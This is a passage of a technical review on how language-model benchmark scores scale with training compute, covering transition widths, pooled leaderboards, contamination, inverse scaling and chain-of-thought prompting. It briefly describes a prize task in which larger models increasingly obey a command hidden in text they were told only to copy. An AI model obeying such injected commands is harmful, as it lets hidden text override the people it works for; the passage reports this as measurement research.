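Some test scores depend more on other factors than on compute. Instruction tuning changed models' instruction-following skill much more than differences in model size and training text did. A pooled curve for IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as using a keyword a set number of times, therefore reflects tuning more than pretraining compute.

### From a capability scale to compute

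Ho and colleagues' scale can also yield a width. They model a benchmark score as σ(α_b(c − D_b)), where c is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. They then relate capability to training compute by

$$c = k \ln C + b$$

with b standing for the quality of the training method. If the floor is zero, the width is 1.91/(α_b k).

To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's models with four sizes each, and got 0.18 for the first Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, an average of 0.168. They suspect that the Llama 3.1 value is too low but found no reason to exclude it. Overtraining of the small models doesn't explain the low value, because according to the loss formula above, overtraining should have made the family look steeper.

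WinoGrande is the easiest benchmark to convert because Ho and colleagues anchored their scale by fixing its slope at 1 and its difficulty at 0. Their curve has no chance floor, so the 10% and 90% marks on this two-option test have to be placed at raw scores of 55% and 95%, which are 2.74 capability units apart. At the average k, an OOM of compute adds 0.387 units, so the transition is 7.1 OOMs wide. The three separate values of k give widths of 6.6, 6.0 and 9.9 OOMs, while the single-recipe runs at Apple gave 5.9.

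The two methods agree reasonably well considering how different they are, but neither has data at the upper mark. A score of 95% requires a capability of 2.94, and the strongest model in the published list, GPT-5, has 2.65.

The same equation separates the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.30 units a year. Ho and colleagues calculate that the compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 a year, but their estimates for individual families range from 1 to 50. They assume that better methods raise every model's capability by the same amount. Improvements that help large runs more than small ones would raise k, narrowing the transition over time.

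### How pooling changes the width

Pooling model families widens the curve if they differ in efficiency for reasons unrelated to their size. Their curves then have different midpoints, and the variances add as they do for questions of different difficulty.

If the largest models also use the best methods, pooling narrows the curve. Suppose the compute of leading models grows 5 times a year, and better methods make each FLOP worth 3 times as much every year. After one year, actual compute has grown by 0.70 OOMs, but scores rise as if it had grown by 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 OOMs. The climb therefore seems to take less compute than it would under any fixed method:

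$$\frac{\text{apparent width}}{\text{true width}} = \frac{\log 5}{\log 5 + \log 3} = 0.59$$

The next table applies both effects to three true widths, with all values in OOMs. The middle columns assume logistic curves and normally distributed differences in efficiency.

| True width | Efficiency varies by 0.5 OOMs (standard deviation) | Efficiency varies by 1 OOM | Methods improve 3 times a year, compute grows 5 times |
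|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 4.2 |

Scatter in efficiency between model families matters most for sharp transitions. If families differ in efficiency by about one order of magnitude (OOM), a leaderboard that pools them could hardly reveal a 1-OOM transition, but a 7-OOM transition would look almost unchanged. Steady improvement in efficiency shrinks all measured widths by the same proportion, and is a larger source of error than scatter for wide transitions.

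Estimates by Ho and colleagues allow a rough check on the size of the second effect. They estimate that capability at the frontier rose 0.55 units a year, with 0.30 of that coming from better methods. That leaves 0.25 for compute, so the apparent width would be about 0.46 times the true width. But their range for the contribution of methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so this ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 down to about 0.1. They expected pooling to raise k, so they measured it within families.

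Pooling model families can make the apparent width too narrow or too wide, depending on how efficiency varies with compute. For a straight-line fit, pooling multiplies the slope by 1 + cov(x, e)/var(x), where x is log compute and e is log efficiency. The covariance is positive when the pool consists of each year's largest models, so the width looks too narrow. Many open leaderboards instead mix recent, efficient small models with older large ones, which can make the covariance negative. If efficiency in such a pool falls by a quarter of an order of magnitude for each extra order of magnitude of compute, the apparent width is a third too large. Plotting release date against compute before correcting a pooled width can help show which case applies.

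### Slopes on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated how scores on two benchmarks rise with training compute across pooled models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, scores rise about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. On MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a collection of competition problems, they rise about 17 points, but with much more scatter around the trend.

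A slope gives the width directly only if it comes from the steepest part of the curve. Many of the GPQA scores were well below the middle of the range, where a logistic curve is less steep. The table therefore shows two conversions, neither of which comes from Epoch AI. The second assumes that the slope applies at a score of 38% on GPQA and 35% on MATH, which are rough guesses at typical scores in the data.

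| | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in raw points per OOM | 12 | 17 |
| Slope in normalised points per OOM | 16 | 17 |
| Width if this is the steepest slope, logistic | 6.9 OOMs | 6.5 OOMs |
| Width if this is the steepest slope, Gompertz | 7.1 OOMs | 6.7 OOMs |
| Width at the typical score, logistic | 3.9 OOMs | 5.9 OOMs |
| Width at the typical score, Gompertz | 5.9 OOMs | 6.7 OOMs |

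MATH comes out at 6 to 7 OOMs either way. For GPQA, anything from 4 to 7 is defensible.

Individual models scatter widely around these slopes. DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, scored 42% on GPQA with about 10²⁴ FLOP. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times as much. At 12 points per OOM, the two models differ in efficiency by about 2 OOMs, though noise in the two scores could account for several tenths of an OOM.

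The Llama 3.1 models allow a comparison within one family. From 8 to 405 billion parameters, or about 1.7 OOMs, GPQA scores rose from 25% to 51%, or 15 points per OOM, which is steeper than the pooled slope. MATH scores rose from 22% to 45%, or 13 points per OOM, which is shallower than the pooled slope and gives a width of 7.1 OOMs for a logistic and 8.3 for a Gompertz. Pooling therefore seems to have widened the GPQA curve and narrowed the MATH curve. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are three models and the GPQA scores have standard errors of 2 to 4 points, but the MATH result is consistent with the especially fast improvement in methods for mathematics in those years.

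Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models scored around chance on GPQA. Some scored clearly below it, such as Mistral 7B at 14%, which Epoch AI attributes to models misunderstanding the question format. If a fit treats these low scores as part of the climb, some of the apparent gain in scientific knowledge is just models learning to answer with a letter.

Uncertain compute adds a further error:

- Epoch AI puts GPT-4 between 8.2 × 10²⁴ and 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 90% confidence.
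- Its figure for Mistral Large starts from a press report that training cost under 20 million euros, and assumes a price per hour and a utilisation rate for the chips.
- Its figure for GLM-4, a Chinese model, relies on a guess at the number of parameters and could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.
- Two methods for Llama 3 70B, a model with published details, gave 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 9.8 × 10²⁴.

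Random errors in the compute estimates spread the points horizontally and flatten the fitted line. If true compute were spread evenly over 1.6 orders of magnitude (about the range from 10²⁴ FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B) and every estimate were as uncertain as GPT-4's, the slope would be about a fifth too shallow and the width nearly a quarter too large. The actual bias is probably smaller, since many open models have good estimates.

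### The upper edge of the leaderboard

Zhang and colleagues avoid part of the pooling problem by fitting the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute rather than the average. Their data include about 5,000 existing evaluations, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and about 2,400 models that they tested themselves. Nearly all the models are post-trained, meaning that someone tuned a pretrained model further, and the scores are plotted against the pretraining compute of the base model.

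At 10²⁴ FLOP, Zhang and colleagues estimate these attainable scores:

| Benchmark | Subject | Score at the 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about a story | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 42.4% |

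They plot the fitted curves but don't list the slopes in compute. One score per benchmark isn't enough to determine a width, so these six curves, which would be the most useful in the pooled literature, can't be compared with the others by width.

Fitting the upper edge of the scores does, however, remove the widening caused by scatter in efficiency. If all models follow the same S-curve, shifted left or right by their efficiency, and the spread of efficiency is the same at every level of compute, then the 98th percentile of scores belongs to models at the 98th percentile of efficiency. Their curve is as wide as the original and lies about two standard deviations to its left, whereas an average over the same models would be wider. Fitting the upper edge does not remove the narrowing that occurs when larger models use better methods.

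To see how the edge moves over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each, and checked it against models from the next period. On GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and BIG-Bench Hard, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In the earliest comparison, newer models exceeded the curve too often on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval.

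Short periods limit the effect of improving methods but don't eliminate it, because they group models by when they appeared, and in early 2025 people were still submitting new versions of Llama 2 alongside versions of much newer models. Some base models also have many more variants than others. In that last period, the Llama 3 8B base model had 197 and Llama 2 70B had 10. With so many more attempts at tuning the small model, its best results are likely to be closer to the best it can achieve, which would make the upper edge too flat.

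On MATH, the best scores at each level of compute later rose mainly for large training runs and changed little for smaller ones. If the ceiling stays the same, this narrows the range of compute over which scores climb from chance to saturation. Most corrections for better methods assume that the whole curve shifts sideways, and this result is evidence against that assumption for mathematics.

A separate fit by number of parameters seems to contradict it. In that fit, the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. However, developers have trained small models on more and more text, so part of the rise may come from additional training compute.

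Pretrained models were already close to the upper edge on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval, so a leaderboard that mixes pretrained and tuned models will have much more scatter on those two benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also found that only the first principal component of the scores at the upper edge clearly rose with compute, whereas Ruan and colleagues had found rising trends within families for the lesser components too. The second and third components may mostly reflect what a developer chose to emphasise, a choice that would stay consistent as one family is scaled up but would be blurred when families are pooled.

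### Contamination and reasoning models

A leaderboard score can also be too high because the model saw the test questions, or very similar ones, in training. One version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best versions scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but the model's name includes "Benchmaxx", which suggests it was tuned to score well on benchmarks. They use this model to explain why they fit a high percentile of scores rather than the best score.

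How contamination affects the width depends on which models have seen the questions. If it inflates scores at low compute, the climb flattens and looks wider. If larger models memorise more of what leaks into their training text, the climb steepens. An older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard may be an extreme case of flattening. By its third period, extra compute made little or no difference to the upper edge of scores on any of its benchmarks except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect severe contamination or benchmarks that had become too old. A fit to those scores would give a very large width or none, although the underlying abilities were still improving with compute.

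They also looked for contamination in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February of that year. If two benchmarks both follow logistic curves in log compute, the log odds of their scores should lie on a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = a + r \ln\frac{m}{1-m}$$

Here y is the AIME score and m is the score on MATH-500, an older set of 500 problems. Models released after the competition could have trained on its questions, which would put them above the line. Among 90 models with comparable MATH-500 scores, the later ones scored slightly higher on AIME, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The test can't detect leaks that inflate both scores, and it could have missed a modest leak of AIME questions alone.

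Reasoning models cause a different problem because their pretraining compute leaves out the reinforcement learning that teaches them to write long solutions before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 81% on MATH Level 5 in Epoch AI's tests, against 58% for Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary model released the same month. At 17 points per OOM, this lead is equivalent to about 1.4 OOMs of pretraining compute. Epoch AI excludes o1 from its trend because there is no compute estimate for the model, but notes that models such as DeepSeek-R1 outperform older models with the same compute.

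Counting the missing reinforcement learning compute would not put these models back on the curve. Even if reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, the total would only double, which is 0.3 OOMs. Most of the lead must come from what the models learn in the extra training, from longer answers or from a better base model. In fits to frontier models, Zhang and colleagues found that scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond but not on MATH Level 5 or a mock AIME. Reasoning models are a likely reason, since they can score very well in mathematics with quite different amounts of pretraining compute.

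The straight line used in the AIME test partly solves the problem of unknown training compute. Its slope r is the steepness of the AIME curve divided by that of the MATH-500 curve, so it equals the MATH-500 width divided by the AIME width. Because compute cancels out of this ratio, a researcher who has measured one benchmark's width in a controlled family could estimate another's from leaderboard scores alone, provided that whatever makes some models more efficient helps equally on both benchmarks.

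## The Inverse Scaling Prize and curves that fall before they rise

On some tasks, scores fall as training compute grows, at least for a while, which researchers call inverse scaling. All the transition widths so far are based on the assumption that scores never fall. A score that drops below chance before it climbs doesn't fit a rising S-curve.

### The contest and its eleven winners

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Entrants had to submit at least 300 questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on it. The organisers offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded eleven third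 prizes but no grand or second prizes, because no task showed convincingly enough that the failure would matter in real use.

The organisers tested the submissions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants couldn't just pick questions that GPT-3 happened to get wrong. Anyone can produce inverse scaling by swapping the "true" and "false" labels on an easy test, so the organisers also had people answer a sample of at least 50 questions per task. These answers matched the key 98% to 100% of the time. The models were trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP.

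McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example question | Right answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the prompt | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection | Complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
| The model imitates human mistakes | Modus Tollens | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Yes | No |
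| An easier task distracts from the real one | Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown | Which of these is a beagle not a type of, a dog or a pigeon? | Pigeon | Dog |
| The solved examples in the prompt mislead | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | David took a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He won. Was he right to take it? | No | Yes |

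In Hindsight Neglect, the question follows ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. A model can therefore get all ten right using only the outcome.

The causes are hypotheses, and some of the evidence is ambiguous. On Modus Tollens, most small models scored near 100% and most large ones near 0%. Because the right answer to every question is "Yes", the drop could reflect a change in which word the models tend to output rather than a loss of logical ability.

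Scores fell below chance at about 10²² FLOP on Hindsight Neglect and, for many model families, on NeQA. In Prompt Injection, a model has to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore a command hidden in one of them. Performance on this task instead improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP, as models learned to copy, then got worse as they began to obey the hidden command.

### The upturn in the largest PaLM model

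Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on four PaLM models. (Jason Wei also led the 2022 survey of emergent abilities.) The largest had used about 4.5 times as much training compute as any model in the contest, or 0.65 OOMs more. With it included, only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six were U-shaped, meaning that the score fell and then rose, and Repetitive Algebra improved throughout. The table shows the accuracy on the U-shaped tasks and on two of the four others:

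| Task | 1B, 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 8B, 3.7 × 10²² | 62B, 2.9 × 10²³ | 540B, 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | U-shaped |
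| NeQA | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 36.7% | Inverse |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | Inverse |

The count of six is somewhat generous. On Sig Figs, Memo Trap and NeQA, the upturn depends entirely on the largest model. On four of the six tasks, that model still did worse than the smallest one, an objection McKenzie and colleagues raise about Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. The labels also involve judgement. Prompt Injection counts as inverse even though its loss fell from 2.2 to 1.7 between the two largest models.

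Even so, the results show that extrapolating a falling score is unsafe. GPT-4 later scored almost perfectly on Modus Tollens and did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM had still shown inverse scaling, but it scored below chance on Memo Trap. All of these models are several generations old, so the table is evidence about the shape of the curves, not about current models' errors.

### How a distractor changes the width

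Wei and colleagues suggest that each of these tasks contains both a real task and a distractor task. Small models can do neither, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, which leads them to the wrong answer. Large models can do the real task and ignore the distractor. The researchers call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

A short calculation, which isn't in either paper, shows what it would mean for the transition width. Take questions with two options. Let t be the share of questions on which a model can do the real task, and d the share on which it can do the distractor task, independently of t. The model is right whenever it can do the real task, wrong when it can do only the distractor, and right half the time when it can do neither. Its normalised accuracy is then

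$$q = t - d(1-t)$$

While t is small, q is close to −d, and a logistic or Gompertz curve can't go below zero. Once a model has fully learned the distractor, d is 1 and q is 2t − 1. Normalised accuracy then reaches 10% when t is 55% and 90% when t is 95%, so the measured transition leaves out the slow early part of the climb in t. This makes it 38% narrower than the transition in t if t follows a logistic curve, and 20% narrower if t follows a Gompertz curve.

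In the next table, t and d both follow logistic curves 4 OOMs wide, and the midpoint of d comes 3 OOMs before the midpoint of t. The plain questions test the easier task directly, as in "Which of these is a beagle a type of?"

| Compute relative to the midpoint of t | Plain questions | Questions with a distractor | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 OOMs | 62.5% | 38.3% | 50.4% |
| −3 OOMs | 75.0% | 27.7% | 51.3% |
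| −2 OOMs | 87.5% | 21.3% | 54.4% |
| −1 OOM | 95.0% | 28.8% | 61.9% |
| 0 | 98.2% | 50.9% | 74.6% |
| +1 OOM | 99.4% | 75.2% | 87.3% |
| +2 OOMs | 99.8% | 90.0% | 94.9% |

On the questions with a distractor, the transition is 2.5 OOMs wide instead of 4, and the 10% mark comes 2.2 OOMs later than it would without one. The last column shows that at −3 OOMs, models score barely above chance on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, although their scores on each kind have already changed a lot.

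Hindsight Neglect gives a rough estimate of the transition's width from real data. Between two PaLM models 0.94 OOMs apart in training compute, the score rose from just below chance to 77% of the way to a perfect score. If both models had fully learned the distractor, the transition is about 1.2 OOMs wide with either curve. This is similar to the limits for GPT-3's three-digit sums, but both results come from a single pair of models.

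### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that cancellation of this kind explains the flat start on several emergent tasks. They tested 56 models as follows:

1. For each question, they took the probability p that a model gave to the right option, as a share of its probability on all the options. They scored it as −(1 − p)², so 0 is perfect and −1 is the worst possible score.
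2. They marked by hand the training compute at which accuracy began to rise sharply. This emergence threshold was about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP for MMLU, 6.3 × 10²² for BIG-Bench arithmetic and 2.0 × 10²³ for the Persian questions.
3. They averaged each question's score over all models below the threshold, sorted the questions by this average, and divided them into ten groups from easiest to hardest.
4. They plotted each group's score against training compute.

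Scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose. Scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again, with the second rise starting near the threshold. Below the threshold, the falls in one group roughly offset the rises in the other, so the overall score stayed flat. Above it, both groups improved and the overall score climbed quickly.

The thresholds are consistent with other data. The MMLU threshold is within the range of 10^22.2 to 10^22.8 FLOP estimated from the Chinchilla models for the benchmark's 10% mark. The threshold for the Persian questions is between the training compute of PaLM 8B, which scored at chance, and that of PaLM 62B, which did not.

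Wu and Lo attribute the U-shaped curve on hard questions to distractors. One of the hardest MMLU questions asks which way heat doesn't flow. Small models gave an average probability of 29% to an option that would be right without the "doesn't", and only 18% to the right one. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest double descent, a known pattern in which larger networks first overfit their training data and then improve again.

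However, the sorting could produce part of the pattern by itself. One of their easy questions asks what is made from cacao seeds. Three Pythia models, from smallest to largest, gave "chocolate" probabilities of 37%, 71% and 32%. The largest split its probability fairly evenly over the four options, so the middle one may have made a confident lucky guess. Sorting questions by the scores of small models puts lucky guesses in the easy group and unlucky ones in the hard group. If models guess confidently at some sizes and cautiously at others, scores on the easy group will rise and then fall, while scores on the hard group will fall and then rise, even without distractors.

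Wu and Lo found no such pattern on ARC, HellaSwag and a BIG-Bench task about stories, which is evidence that sorting isn't the whole explanation. But scores on those three tasks improve steadily with scale, so lucky guesses may matter less there. A stronger test would sort the questions using half the model families and plot the scores of the other half.

The result also depends on how they measured probability. When they used the raw probability of the right answer, without dividing by the total for all the options, scores on arithmetic and the Persian questions no longer fell at any point. On the hardest of these questions, small models gave almost no probability to any of the options. The U-shaped curve therefore describes how a model chooses among the given options, not whether it becomes more likely to produce the right answer unprompted.

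### Forecasting from the two groups

Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the threshold. It divides the questions into three groups and fits one polynomial to the easy group's scores and another to the hard group's. The average of the two curves predicts the overall score, and a straight line fitted to the same models converts that score into accuracy.

Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise on MMLU, while a logistic curve fitted to the same models did not. On arithmetic, the logistic curve's forecast was fairly accurate but missed the acceleration. On a task about analogies, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted too large a rise, while the logistic curve predicted none.

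Wu and Lo chose the threshold for these forecasts by looking at a plot that included the larger models, and a developer with only the small models wouldn't know where to place it. They also chose polynomials of degree 5 and 2 because they expected those shapes. A polynomial has no ceiling, so the method can indicate when a transition starts but not how wide it is.

### What a flat stretch does to a logistic fit

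The flat lower end of a logistic curve contains information about its slope, because the score is already growing exponentially there. But if a score is flat because gains and losses cancel, its level can't be used to predict the rise that follows.

Suppose a model at the emergence threshold has a normalised accuracy of 2%, a model trained with a hundredth of that compute also scores 2%, and a model trained with ten times the threshold compute scores 30%. A logistic curve through the smallest and largest models is 4.3 OOMs wide and reaches 10% a third of an OOM before the threshold, where the real score is still about 2%. A curve through the two larger models is 1.4 OOMs wide and reaches 10% about half an OOM after the threshold. Treating the flat stretch as the tail of the curve therefore makes the transition appear to start almost an OOM too early and to be three times as wide. A curve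 fitted to only the two smaller models would be a horizontal line.

Leaving out scores close to chance, as Krajewski and colleagues did, avoids most of this error.

### How many tasks scale predictably

To find out how common irregular curves are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues that had tested models on 46 tasks. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds:

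- inverse, where the score gets worse
- nonmonotonic, where it changes direction
- noisy, where it improves but with a lot of scatter
- trendless
- breakthrough, where an S-curve fits better than their preferred formula

The 39% is the share of tasks that Lourie and colleagues count as predictable, meaning that the score is close to a straight line in exp(c × loss) for some constant c. They plot performance against loss on held-out text, not against training compute. A task with a clean S-shape counts as a failure because a straight line can't extrapolate it, so some of the 28 failures could still have a well-defined transition width.

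They also found that a task can change category from one project to another. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean trend in a second set of models, perhaps partly because the two projects used different numbers of answer options. BoolQ showed a clearer trend in the first set than in the second, where it looked trendless because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

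*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, which fits the reversal on CoQA.

Krajewski and colleagues argue that fits to benchmark scores hold only above a compute threshold that differs from task to task. Their accurate forecasts on twelve benchmarks support this, and a flat or erratic stretch at low compute is compatible with it. But none of the twelve was designed to mislead models, and PaLM's scores on Redefine were still falling at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more compute than the largest Apple run used. A developer also can't tell in advance where the threshold for a new task is.

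Inverse scaling on individual questions may be common even when the average score rises. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse on 3.9% to 11.3% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The share was lowest on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and highest on BoolQ, and the pattern appeared in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. Some of these declines would occur by chance because the scores are noisy. Selecting the questions on which larger models did worse also exaggerates the gap, unless someone measures it again with newly generated answers.

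*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looks for a similar decline when a model uses more computation to answer a question. Its curves don't show the effect of training compute, so they have no transition width in the sense used here.

### Curves that are allowed to bend

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that can turn. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, it looks like several straight segments joined by smooth bends, or "breaks". If y is the error rate and C the training compute, the formula with n breaks is

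$$y = a + bC^{-c_0}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\left(\frac{C}{d_i}\right)^{1/f_i}\right)^{-c_i f_i}$$

Here a is the error that remains with unlimited compute, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the steepness of the first segment. Each break adds three constants: its position d, the change in steepness c, and f, which is small for a sharp bend and large for a gradual one. The steepness can change sign at a break, so the curve can change direction, which most older formulas don't allow.

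The logistic curve is a special case. With one break, a and c₀ equal to zero, and c₁f₁ equal to 1, the formula becomes

$$y = \frac{b}{1+(C/d_1)^{1/f_1}}$$

If b is the error rate of guessing, normalised accuracy follows a logistic curve with its midpoint at d₁ and a width of 1.91f₁ orders of magnitude.

This flexibility requires many constants. The version with one break, which Krajewski and colleagues tried on the Apple runs, has six, and the version with two breaks has nine. A U-shape that starts at chance needs two breaks, one where the error starts to grow and one where it starts to shrink. If the first segment is flat at a known chance level, two of the nine constants are fixed, but the other seven must still be fitted, and there are only four PaLM data points per task. With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit to existing data is weak evidence for it.

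Caballero and colleagues therefore tested it on held-out results from larger training sets. It gave the best forecast in 15 of 20 language cases, including 7 of the 10 BIG-Bench tests. The best alternatives each came first in 2 cases. The horizontal axis was the amount of training data, not compute. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) classes the formula as a method that gives a single best curve without a range of uncertainty.

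The formula also can't locate a bend without data from beyond it. Caballero and colleagues trained small models on four-digit addition, averaging more than 1,000 runs for each amount of training data. The curve bent at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of it accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720, about 1.7 times as many. They needed those runs even though their data were far less noisy than a developer's would be with one run per model size.

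## BIG-Bench Hard with and without written reasoning

The same trained model can get different scores with different prompts. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include written reasoning, and the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. On some tasks, this raises a model's score from chance to nearly perfect without further training. The training compute a model needs to score above chance therefore depends on both the task and the prompt.

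The usual test of this is BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which Suzgun and colleagues (2022) selected from the BIG-Bench tasks. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they removed:

- tasks with more than three subtasks
- tasks with fewer than 103 questions
- tasks without scores from human raters
- tasks that use neither multiple choice nor exact match
- tasks on which the best reported model beat the average human rater

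This left 23 tasks on which GPT-3, PaLM and several other Google models fell short of the average human rater when they answered directly. The last criterion favours tasks on which direct answers had worked badly, so written reasoning probably helps more on BBH than it would on a random sample of BIG-Bench.

### Three tasks by model size

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) lists scores for each task. (The first author is Jerry Wei, not the Jason Wei of the emergence survey.) The paper uses Suzgun and colleagues' prompts, each with three solved examples. It tests versions of PaLM that were instruction-tuned, or trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. One 62-billion-parameter version was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 780 billion, which brings its training compute to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

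| Task and chance score | Prompt | 8B, 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 62B, 2.9 × 10²³ | 62B with more text, 4.8 × 10²³ | 540B, 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Lies, 50% | Direct | 51.6% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoning | 49.6% | 89.6% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| Temporal Sequences, 25% | Direct | 14.4% | 31.6% | 33.6% | 76.4% |
| | Reasoning | 25.6% | 39.6% | 67.6% | 89.2% |
| Object Counting, near 0% | Direct | 32.0% | 51.2% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
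| | Reasoning | 29.2% | 48.8% | 68.4% | 88.4% |
| BBH average, about 25% | Direct | 36.2% | 47.1% | 50.5% | 57.8% |
| | Reasoning | 30.5% | 44.9% | 54.4% | 65.8% |

In Web of Lies, several people say whether others are lying, and the model has to work out whether the last person is telling the truth. When models answer directly, only the largest scores above chance, and only slightly. The 62-billion-parameter model gets nine in ten questions right when it writes out its reasoning first.

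Two other tasks show a similar pattern. On multistep arithmetic, no model gets more than 2% right when answering directly, but the largest gets 32.8% with written reasoning. On tracking three shuffled objects, no model beats the 33% expected from guessing when answering directly, but the largest gets 64.0% with reasoning.

On some tasks, performance is flat across smaller models but rises in larger ones even without written reasoning. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) builds a test suite partly from BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM, answering directly, stays flat at 8 and 62 billion parameters and then improves at 540 billion.

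Small differences in these scores may be sampling noise. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) counts 6,511 questions in BBH's 27 subtasks, or about 240 per subtask. At that size, a subtask score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points.

### Separating a shift from a change of width

Reasoning could move a curve to lower compute, make it narrower, or both. Suppose both curves are logistic, with midpoints m and widths w, and use the subscripts d for direct answers and r for reasoning. The compute that reasoning saves at normalised accuracy q, in OOMs, is then

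$$\text{saving}(q) = (m_d - m_r) + \frac{w_d - w_r}{4.39}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the two curves are equally wide, the saving in training compute is the same at every score. If the reasoning curve is narrower, the saving grows with the score and can be negative at low scores, where reasoning hurts performance.

On Temporal Sequences, reasoning comes closest to shifting the curve without changing its width. Logistic curves calculated from the 62- and 540-billion-parameter models are about 1.3 OOMs wide both with and without reasoning. Reasoning lowers the midpoint by 0.3 OOMs, so it was worth about as much as doubling the training compute. Gompertz curves give the same shift, but their width falls from 1.6 OOMs without reasoning to 1.2 OOMs with it, so the width may also have changed modestly. Changing the smaller model's no-reasoning score by one standard error would change the width of the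 no-reasoning curve by about 0.2 OOMs.

For Web of Lies, the shift can only be estimated as a range. The largest model's direct score is 19% of the way from chance to perfect. With reasoning, the score passes that level somewhere between the 8- and 62-billion-parameter models, so reasoning reduces the compute needed for that score by 0.9 to 1.8 OOMs, a factor of 9 to 68. The reasoning curve is roughly 1 OOM wide. The direct curve has only one point above chance, too few to estimate its width or midpoint.

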